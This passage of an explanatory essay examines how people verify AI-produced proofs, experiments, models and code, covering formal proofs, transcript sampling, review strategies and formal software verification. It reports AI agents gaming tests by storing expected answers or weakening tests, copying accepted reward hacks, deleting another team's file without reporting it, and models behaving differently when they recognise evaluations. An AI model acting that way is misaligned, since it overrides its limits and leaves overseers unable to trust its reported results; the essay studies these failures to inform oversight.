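The Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to stack balls, shows the difference between human review and machine checking. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in formal languages, which finished in 2014. Machine checking removed the doubt, but writing the formal proof took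 far more human work than refereeing had. AI has changed that, because it can now write formal proofs. Programmers can use the same method to prove properties of software.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof checker can't detect when a formal statement differs from what the author meant to prove. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One could write this in Lean as "the gap between a prime and the next one is at most 2 infinitely often". But Lean's natural numbers stop at zero, so it calculates 11 − 13 as 0. If someone subtracts the larger prime from the smaller by mistake, every gap is 0 and the statement is trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of that statement, but it wouldn't prove the conjecture.

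The order of a few words can matter just as much. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one must set n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on up to three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis says that there is a limit to how far:

$$\exists\,\delta>0 \text{ such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in } O(2^{\delta n}) \text{ steps}$$

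To refute it, one must show that for every δ above zero, however small, some single algorithm solves all the puzzles within that time. The statement that each puzzle has a fast algorithm is true but useless, because for any one puzzle there is an algorithm that simply prints the right answer. The formal definition of a "step" also matters, because any puzzle would be quick to solve if one step could include an unlimited calculation.

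People therefore still have to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. These are usually far shorter than the proof, and readers can test them on cases they already know, for example by using Lean to compute the gap between 11 and 13. But the readers must know the subject, and a new area of mathematics may need many new definitions. An AI can help compare the formal statement with the original, though it may misunderstand the original in the same way as the AI that wrote the proof.

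### Correctness is cheap, understanding isn't

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm for it ten days before OpenAI's release. A proof checker let specialists confirm the statement and start asking why it was true, when they might otherwise have spent months looking for a mistake in such a surprising result.

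Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A simpler proof doesn't make a checked theorem more certain, but it lets people see which idea the proof depends on and where else they might use it. The speed is encouraging, but few AI-proved theorems will attract as much attention as this one, which concerned a hypothesis central to the field and led many experts to drop other work to look at it.

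AI can also help shorten proofs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 400 lines an hour, the Cisco study's guideline for code, the original would take 43,500 hours to read and the short version 190, which is more than a month of full-time reading. This is only an illustration, since formal proofs aren't written for people to read from start to finish. A person could also follow every line without seeing the main idea.

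A proof checker also doesn't assess a theorem's importance, so someone has to decide which results deserve a talk, a place in a textbook or a year of a student's work. The refutation created work of this kind, because many papers had shown that a problem was hard *if* the hypothesis was true. Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. Researchers now have to find out which of the problems have fast solutions and which are hard for some other reason.

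### Why experiments have no proof checker

A theorem follows from its axioms, so a program can check its proof without experimental data, but a claim that a protein slows the growth of a tumour depends on what happens in cells and patients. A program can check the statistics in a paper that makes such a claim, but not whether someone mislabelled a sample or whether mice respond as people do. Hall makes the same comparison in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, and notes that scientists must make a protein in the laboratory and test it in a living system to learn whether a prediction about it is right.

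In biomedicine, Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes each test as slow, costly and only partly informative. The last problem gets worse when AI supplies more guesses. Suppose that a share p of the hypotheses that scientists test are true, and that an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The chance that a positive result is right is then

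$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

If one hypothesis in ten is true, a positive result is right 64% of the time. If AI makes hypotheses so easy to produce that only one in a hundred is true, that falls to 14%. A second independent experiment with a positive result raises the two figures to 97% and 72%, but it takes laboratory time that could have gone to testing another hypothesis. If AI's hypotheses are better than people's, a larger share of them will be true, and a positive result will be right more often.

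Scientists already report having more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

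A longer list of hypotheses can be fine if scientists choose the best ones to test and ignore the rest. But the scientists in the survey reported a shift towards safer questions. As Hall points out, the sample came from online panels and may include too many frequent AI users. Most of the researchers who conducted the survey also work for a company that sells AI.

Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time AI saves. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Most therefore kept at least three quarters of the time they saved, which is five and a quarter hours for someone who saves seven.

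*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) used OpenAI's records, rather than scientists' recollections, to study over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT, by consulting a textbook or running the code.

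Robots could run more of the experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that most experiments that can be automated are still in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories are expensive, and a robot can't make cells divide or a disease progress faster.

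## Who checks new AI models and the experiments behind them?

A programmer who suspects that a checkout subtracts a discount twice can find and read the line responsible, but nobody can check a trained AI model this way. The model consists of weights, often many billions of numbers, which a training program has adjusted until the model's output fits its training data. No single weight contains a rule about discounts or honesty. Another round of training can shift nearly all the weights slightly, so a reviewer can't tell by comparing the old and new weights whether the model will behave better or worse.

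People therefore review what goes into a model and what comes out. They can read the training code like any other program, although a mistake there may make the model slightly worse without causing a crash. They can also inspect the training data and test results, and read transcripts of what the model wrote and did in particular tasks.

There is too much training data to read in full. One person reading a trillion words nonstop at 250 a minute would need about 7,600 years. People have to rely on samples and on programs that filter the rest, but small amounts of bad data can matter. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in other areas. If 1% of the examples are bad, someone who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad example, but still has to recognise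 it.

### What samples of behaviour can reveal

Reading transcripts works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its tasks, the chance that n random transcripts include at least one example is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For 1,000 transcripts, this gives:

| How often the model misbehaves | Chance of at least one example | Cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
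| 1 in 100 tasks | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 |

If a reviewer finds no problems in n transcripts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of problems is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 clean transcripts, which is 250 hours of reading at five minutes each.

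The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, which is increasingly doubtful. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked transcripts of automated tests on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and an AI judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The judge gave 43% of the transcripts a score that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

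If those transcripts provide no evidence about ordinary use, only 1,710 of 3,000 clean transcripts count, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 570. That loss is modest, but it would be much worse if the model tended to recognise tests in the situations where it would otherwise do something harmful. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

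### What laboratories disclose

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which the company also considers somewhat high.

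A reviewer who spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing code, Google's old median, would need about 21 hours a week to review eight times as many lines at the same speed.

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When the company checked the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that these reviews would have caught about a third of them. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviews are useful. In its essay, Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, but doesn't give the rate of false alarms from Claude's reviews or say how many changes a person also reads, or for how long.

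AI also does some of the checking on research. In one experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost roughly $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

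Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its employees' most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged whether it had succeeded. Since Epoch AI found that models can prefer their own output to better human work, the 76% may be too high. The size of the increase is harder to explain by this bias, unless the judge also became more lenient.

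Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates checks that can block an action from those that find a problem afterwards. The first group includes pull-request reviews and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. The second includes automated monitoring of records. The report also contains Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's equivalent document for GPT-6.2 also covers internal use and the risk of AI improving itself.

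In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less sure of its earlier assessments. The card also states that tests by METR, an outside research group, were consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the risk from automated AI research remained low.

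None of these figures measures how much people read. A score on 43% of transcripts doesn't show how many a person opened, and METR's agreement doesn't show how many testers it used or how many days they had. An outsider can estimate how long a Google programmer spent on a code change, but can't do the same for a new model from these disclosures.

Longer documents wouldn't necessarily fix this. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting that, although its model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could find out how many transcripts people read,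 but the public would learn the number only if the evaluators were free to publish it.

### How an AI-run experiment can mislead

In a typical machine-learning experiment, an agent changes how a model is trained, trains it, measures its score on a test and writes up the result. The conclusion can be wrong even when the write-up is clear and the score is real.

Anthropic tests every new model by having it make some training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A model may have found a faster method, or it may have gamed the test by storing the answers that the checks expect and skipping the calculation. The speed and the passed checks would look the same in both cases, so someone has to look at how the code became faster.

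Test answers can also leak. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a test task with information it wouldn't have in the real setting. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a public project might find a later version that already contains the fix. Leaked answers in the training data have a similar effect. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions unaided but saw the answers to a fifth of all the questions in training. It will score about 68% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%), and a researcher may credit the extra 8 points to a new training method.

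Selective reporting can mislead even when every run is honest. Suppose an agent tries 100 variations of a training method, none of which makes a difference, and chance typically moves a score up or down by 1 point. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than average. If the agent reports only that one, the reader sees an improvement that will probably disappear when someone repeats the experiment. People do this too, but an agent can try 100 variations overnight. The reviewer therefore needs the log of every run as well as the write-up.

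Evaluators have started using AI to search for such faults. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an AI monitor read the full record of reasoning and actions from each test. To estimate how much the monitor missed, AISI tried it on cheating that people had already identified. NIST used a similar tool, and people confirmed each successful cheat it reported. Human confirmation removes false alarms but can't recover cheats the tool never flagged. Testing a tool on known examples helps estimate how many it misses, but those examples can't include kinds of cheating nobody has noticed. Both institutes accept that their tools may miss cases.

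### How often agents cheat

The security firm Gray Swan began publishing the cheating rates of leading models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Selected results are:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
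| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's definition of cheating thus includes crossing a boundary as well as tampering with a score, and only some of the cheating it covers would distort an experiment. The smallest differences mean little, since 0.3 percentage points is about one run in 300, but the gap between 1% and 63% is far too large to dismiss.

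Cawley (2026) relays the worry stated in the title, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The worry is reasonable, but these scenarios can't show how often a model cheats in a laboratory's own research.

Even a low rate of cheating can mislead people who read only the most promising results. Suppose that agents run 1,000 experiments and cheat in 8 of them, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, and that each cheat looks like a success. If 2% of the honest experiments succeed, there will also be about 20 real successes. About 29% of the 28 apparent successes will then be fake, so a reviewer can't treat the overall cheating rate of 0.8% as the chance that an impressive result is wrong.

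### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents that share their work can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

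When agents running a small OpenAI model worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Agents in teams could see the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. At that rate, if a reviewer accepted one cheat from a 16-agent team and all the others saw it, about 14 of the other 15 would cheat too.

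Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. They could see from the record that the cheat passed the faulty test, which correct code always failed. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

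Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating a lot if they came early. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Real research teams may do better. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may depend on the task. Agents didn't always keep cheating, either. Those that had seen an accepted cheat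 cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes.

The results nevertheless mean that a missed fault can do more harm than the earlier calculation assumed, since it counted each escaped defect only once. If agents build on a shared record, a cheat that passes review early can lead to many more, and finding the first one later may not undo the rest.

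### Can people oversee research without reading each step?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) considered a future in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. He argued that people wouldn't have to slow this research down to control it. Many people assumed that human involvement would make the research safer but slower, so competition would push people out.

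Drexler's reply depends on separating three human roles. *Participation* means doing or approving steps in the research process, which can delay it. *Guidance* means setting objectives and judging results. *Monitoring* means watching things like information flows, resource use and the abilities of finished components, so that people can step in. People can guide and monitor research from outside the cycle of experiments, so a laboratory could stop approving each experiment and still decide what the research is for and whether to use its results.

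Drexler also distinguished basic research from applications. A better training algorithm has no effect on the outside world until someone builds a product with it. People can spend their time on the product, where he thought human oversight adds value because the aim is to make something people want. He didn't claim this was enough to prevent harm, and noted that people may want things that turn out badly.

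Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors shows how this could work. People set the goal and the scoring rules but didn't have to approve each experiment during the agents' 800 hours of work. Testing the result on full-scale models was enough to reveal that it didn't transfer cleanly.

The main objection is that faults introduced during research can carry over into the products. People who use an algorithm that fails to speed up training will notice the failure, but a model that generates training data can pass on a fault without making the next model less capable. Anthropic itself warns that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Gamed metrics would also make people worse at guiding the research, because they would base their decisions on false results.

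How much this matters depends on whether tests of the finished model reveal its faults. Suppose research takes 1,000 steps and leaves an average of 2 lasting faults. If people read half the steps and catch every fault in them, 1 fault remains on average. If they read none of the steps but their tests of the finished model catch 90% of faults, 0.2 remain, so Drexler's approach is safer as well as faster. But if the faults are rare behaviours and the tests catch only 10%, 1.8 remain, and reading half the steps would have been safer.

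Drexler's argument is therefore strong for faults that tests can measure, such as slow code or a method that doesn't work at full scale. It is weaker for a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks or recognises when it is being tested. His separation of research from applications has also become less clear, because Anthropic both sells Claude to the public and uses it to write the code behind later models.

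### The 14-day wait

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic won't use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. The commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step. Amodei has said that the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters reporting cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

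The wait could give people time to look for a newly trained model's faults before those faults enter its successor. In fourteen days, ten of them working days, ten people reading transcripts for six hours a day at five minutes each could get through 7,200. If every transcript showed no misbehaviour and was typical of ordinary use, they could rule out misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 2,400. Ninety days would allow about 46,000 transcripts and lower the limit to roughly 1 in 15,000.

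Outside testers could also use the two weeks to repeat suspicious experiments, and engineers could examine the training data behind a bad result. That is probably enough time to find a common fault and decide not to use the model for research, but it leaves little time to retrain the model and test it again.

The commitment as quoted doesn't require anyone to do these checks. It also allows older models to continue capabilities research and the new one to do other work. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and discusses a scenario in which six more generations of Claude are enough to reach dangerous abilities. Six such waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development.

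## How can limited human attention cover more work?

When agents write more code than people can read, a team has to choose what to leave unread. Some engineers now argue that people should stop reviewing most or all code, while others insist that a person must approve every change.

### Must a person review every change?

StrongDM, a security software company, started an AI team in July 2025. The team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy (2026), who co-founded the team, describes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* how it checks its programs instead.

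Ordinary tests weren't enough, because the agents took shortcuts. An agent can pass a narrow test by making a function return "true" for any input, or by rewriting a test stored with the code. So the team writes "scenarios" and often keeps them outside the code. For an online shop, a scenario might describe a customer who applies a discount, changes the delivery address and pays. An AI model then helps judge what share of the runs would have satisfied the customer. The team also built imitations of the services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

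No reviewer could work through that many situations by reading. But scenarios cover only what somebody thought to include, and security flaws often lie in uses nobody imagined. McCarthy gives no figures for faults that customers found later, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. It is also expensive. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $220,000 over 220 working days, though that also pays for writing the code.

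Monperrus (2026) argues more generally in *The End of Code Review* that if people must approve everything agents write, the queue grows as the agents get faster, and hurried reviewers approve changes that merely look right. The result is long delays and a false sense of safety. Monperrus would let other agents check most changes, leaving people to review high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

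Monperrus's worry about hurried approval fits what happened at He and colleagues' company, where silent approvals nearly tripled. But the evidence doesn't support his claim that agents can already serve every purpose of review. The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested missed over a quarter of the known bugs in public code, and agents did worse on private code. Monperrus offers no new data, and for the claim that reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code he cites a 2015 article that predates coding agents.

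By contrast, the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells teams not to deploy AI-written code unless a person has reviewed and approved it. Each change needs a human owner who answers for it, and approval from an AI reviewer doesn't count. OWASP also warns that agents get tests to pass by deleting or weakening them. For example, an agent may change a test that required the right answer so that it accepts any answer. McCarthy noticed the same behaviour and responded by keeping checks away from the agents, while OWASP wants a person to read the agents' changes.

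Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, voted on AI in August 2026. Under the winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, but no second reader is required. This is weaker than the rule Newman and colleagues attribute to both Debian and OWASP, which is human review of every pull request. The winning text beat a complete ban by 287 votes to 115. The ban's supporters had argued that Debian shouldn't produce as much code as possible for a shrinking number of volunteers to review.

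None of these four documents measures how many faults its preferred method misses. Experiments could test that, but accountability is a separate question, because a tool that finds more faults still can't be held responsible for the ones it misses. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach inverts the way we assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. This is a good objection, but requiring someone to sign off doesn't solve the problem if they have no time to read what they're approving.

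*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which agents help prepare and review each change and people make the decisions at fixed points. Nobody has tested the full proposal, and the people making decisions would still need a way to save time.

### Asking more of authors

One way to save reviewers' time is to have authors find more of the faults first. Newman and colleagues asked developers which of 14 general strategies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. Ten of the strategies, in order of reported helpfulness, were:

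| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own changes before submitting | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent behind a change | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
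| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
| The team improves how it decides what to review first | 17% | 8% |
| The team discusses its review culture | 22% | 3% |

In a separate question about AI tools, the highest-ranked strategy, and the most common at 69%, was for authors to run an AI review before asking a person for one.

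The order partly reflects how many people had come across each strategy. Dividing the last column by the one before it suggests that about 60% of those who had seen size limits put them in their top two, close to the 66% for authors' own reviews. The figure for training sessions is over 80%. These ratios are rough, because someone who had seen only two strategies would naturally choose both.

Newman and colleagues point out that reported helpfulness doesn't prove an effect. The respondents were also answering as reviewers, so they had good reason to like strategies that shift work to someone else. The survey didn't measure how much time authors lost.

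Even so, author checks could help a lot. In the earlier example, 300 changes contained 60 faults, and busy reviewers let 39 through. If authors removed half the faults before review and reviewers still caught 35% of the rest, about 20 would escape. Even if reviewers trusted the authors' checks so much that they caught nothing, 30 would escape, still fewer than 39.

That calculation fails if authors don't check the work themselves. An author who doesn't understand a change can ask the same AI that wrote it to look again, then pass on its answer. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting, then runs it again himself to see whether they did.

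Splitting a 1,000-line change into five makes each piece easier to understand, but reviewers still have 1,000 lines to read and must also work out how the pieces fit together. Splitting works well when each piece makes sense alone. Otherwise, five reviewers may each approve a harmless-looking part of a bad design.

### Reading the riskiest changes first

A team can decide how much review each change needs based on the files it touches, its size, its author's experience, or the output of a program trained on past failures. It might then require two reviewers for payment code, one for ordinary features and none for spelling corrections. Guidance from Defra, the British government's environment department, requires a second reviewer for security-critical code, while Meta automatically approves low-risk changes.

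How much this helps depends on how well the sorting works. Suppose the team with 300 changes stops skimming all of them and reads only the riskiest 100, with its old care. Skimming found 35% of the faults, and careful reading finds 50%. If s is the share of all faults that are in those 100 changes, careful reading finds more only if

$$0.5\,s > 0.35, \quad \text{so} \quad s > 70\%$$

If the riskiest third contains 60% of the faults, the team finds 18 of the 60 instead of 21. It may still be better off, because the faults it finds are probably more serious. A fault that charges customers twice can matter more than twenty misaligned buttons, so the team should compare the harm it prevents rather than the number of faults it finds.

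If the sorting puts a dangerous change in the group that is approved automatically, nobody reads it. If a team approves 200 changes a week this way and 1% of them are dangerous, two get through each week, or about 100 a year. Tests and AI reviewers may stop some, but AI reviewers do worst on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the project. Yang and colleagues therefore advise giving complex changes both more human review and more automated review.

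Sorting can fail in several ways. A small change isn't necessarily safe, because one line can switch off a password check. A program trained on past reverts learns only about faults that somebody noticed. Descriptions of changes are also unreliable, because agents often edit files outside their assigned task. OWASP calls this the most common way that review of agents' work fails, though it gives no data. A reviewer who expects a spelling correction may overlook a new line in a script that runs whenever someone builds the program and has access to the company's passwords. OWASP lists build scripts, deployment settings and the files that instruct agents among those that need extra scrutiny. A sorting program can check for these files by name, regardless of the description.

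Newman and colleagues also asked reviewers how they divided their own attention:

| Approach | Share who used it | Estimated chance of being ranked most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating on certain parts of a change | 57% | 16% |
| Spending more time on review | 34% | 16% |
| Reviewing a smaller area of the code | 30% | 15% |
| Judging risk to decide how closely to read | 36% | 13% |

The differences in the last column are too small to distinguish these four. A reviewer who concentrates on one part of a change may also miss problems in another.

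### Checking a random sample

A team that approves some changes without reading them can still find out how many are faulty by auditing a random sample. If a share p of the changes are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

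If one of the n changes is faulty, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 changes instead of 3,000.

The formula holds only if auditors recognise every faulty change they read. If they recognise only a share d, the limit becomes about 3/(nd). The table gives the sample size a team needs and the time it takes to read the sample at 40 minutes a change, the rough figure from Google's logs.

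| Fault rate to rule out | Clean changes needed if auditors miss nothing | Reading time | Clean changes needed if auditors miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 200 hours | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 hours | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 hours | 60,000 |

The work in the second row already takes one person about a year. The last column is probably more realistic than the second, because reviewers miss many planted faults. The team can't learn d from a clean audit, but it can estimate d by planting known faults in the sample. If auditors never recognise a certain kind of flaw, no sample is large enough to rule it out.

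Audits also give little protection against rare disasters. Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes a year and has shown that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are faulty. Up to 100 faulty changes could still get through. If each costs $1,000 to repair, the company loses at most $100,000. But if one of them exposes every customer's medical records, the low fault rate does nothing to limit the harm. To rule out a fault that occurs once in a million changes, the company would have to audit three million changes and find no such fault, so a team needs some other protection for the code where one could occur.

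A random audit is much better for estimating how common faults are than for catching them. If people read a random 5% of changes, they can find at most about 5% of the faults. The estimate also goes out of date when the company switches to a new model, which may happen before reviewers have finished reading 3,000 changes.

Audits are most useful for checking whether changes were sorted correctly by risk. A team could read a random sample of 50 automatically approved changes each month, which takes about 33 hours. After six months without finding a fault, it could conclude that the fault rate in that group was probably below 1%. If an early sample contained several faults, the team could tighten the rules before approving thousands more changes. This safeguard takes little reviewer time, but Newman and colleagues didn't include random audits among the 36 strategies they asked about.

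### Reading the tests instead of the code

People can also read the tests a program must pass instead of the program itself. A test for a checkout might state that a $100 order with a $20 discount costs $80. That takes seconds to read, even if the checkout code runs to thousands of lines. But the test covers only one case, and the code could still go wrong when the discount is larger than the order.

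Reading the tests helps only if an agent can't change them unnoticed. OWASP advises people to review every change an agent makes to a test, and to write the tests for passwords, permissions and encryption by hand. Automatic rules can flag a change that deletes tests. The tests are much less to read than the whole program, but someone still has to notice which cases are missing.

Formal verification uses a proof to cover all cases instead of checking them individually. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a person or an AI proves that the program meets it. A proof checker confirms every step, so nobody has to read the proof.

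Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost everyone. The best-known example is seL4, the central part of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. The work took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reported that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

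The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the researchers automatically turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input could make the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

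- They apply to 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes its input to a library.
- For any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program finishes normally. It doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail one of the checks that programmers wrote into the code.
- They assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type much less common in ordinary computers than Intel's x86.

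The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try them all. While working on the proofs, Claude found and helped fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

These proofs establish much less than the one for seL4. Klein and colleagues proved that the system did what its specification required, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a library doesn't fail in certain ways. A library that calculates every discount wrongly could still pass. The narrow aim also made the project possible at this scale, because "doesn't crash" means the same for every library and fuzz tests already existed. Proving that a library gives the right answers requires a specification written for that library, which sometimes already exists.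 For example, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program compiled for x86 processors. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions.

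### When the specification is wrong

A correct proof doesn't help if the specification leaves out what matters. Suppose the online shop specifies that, for every order,

$$0 \le \text{amount charged} \le \text{full price}$$

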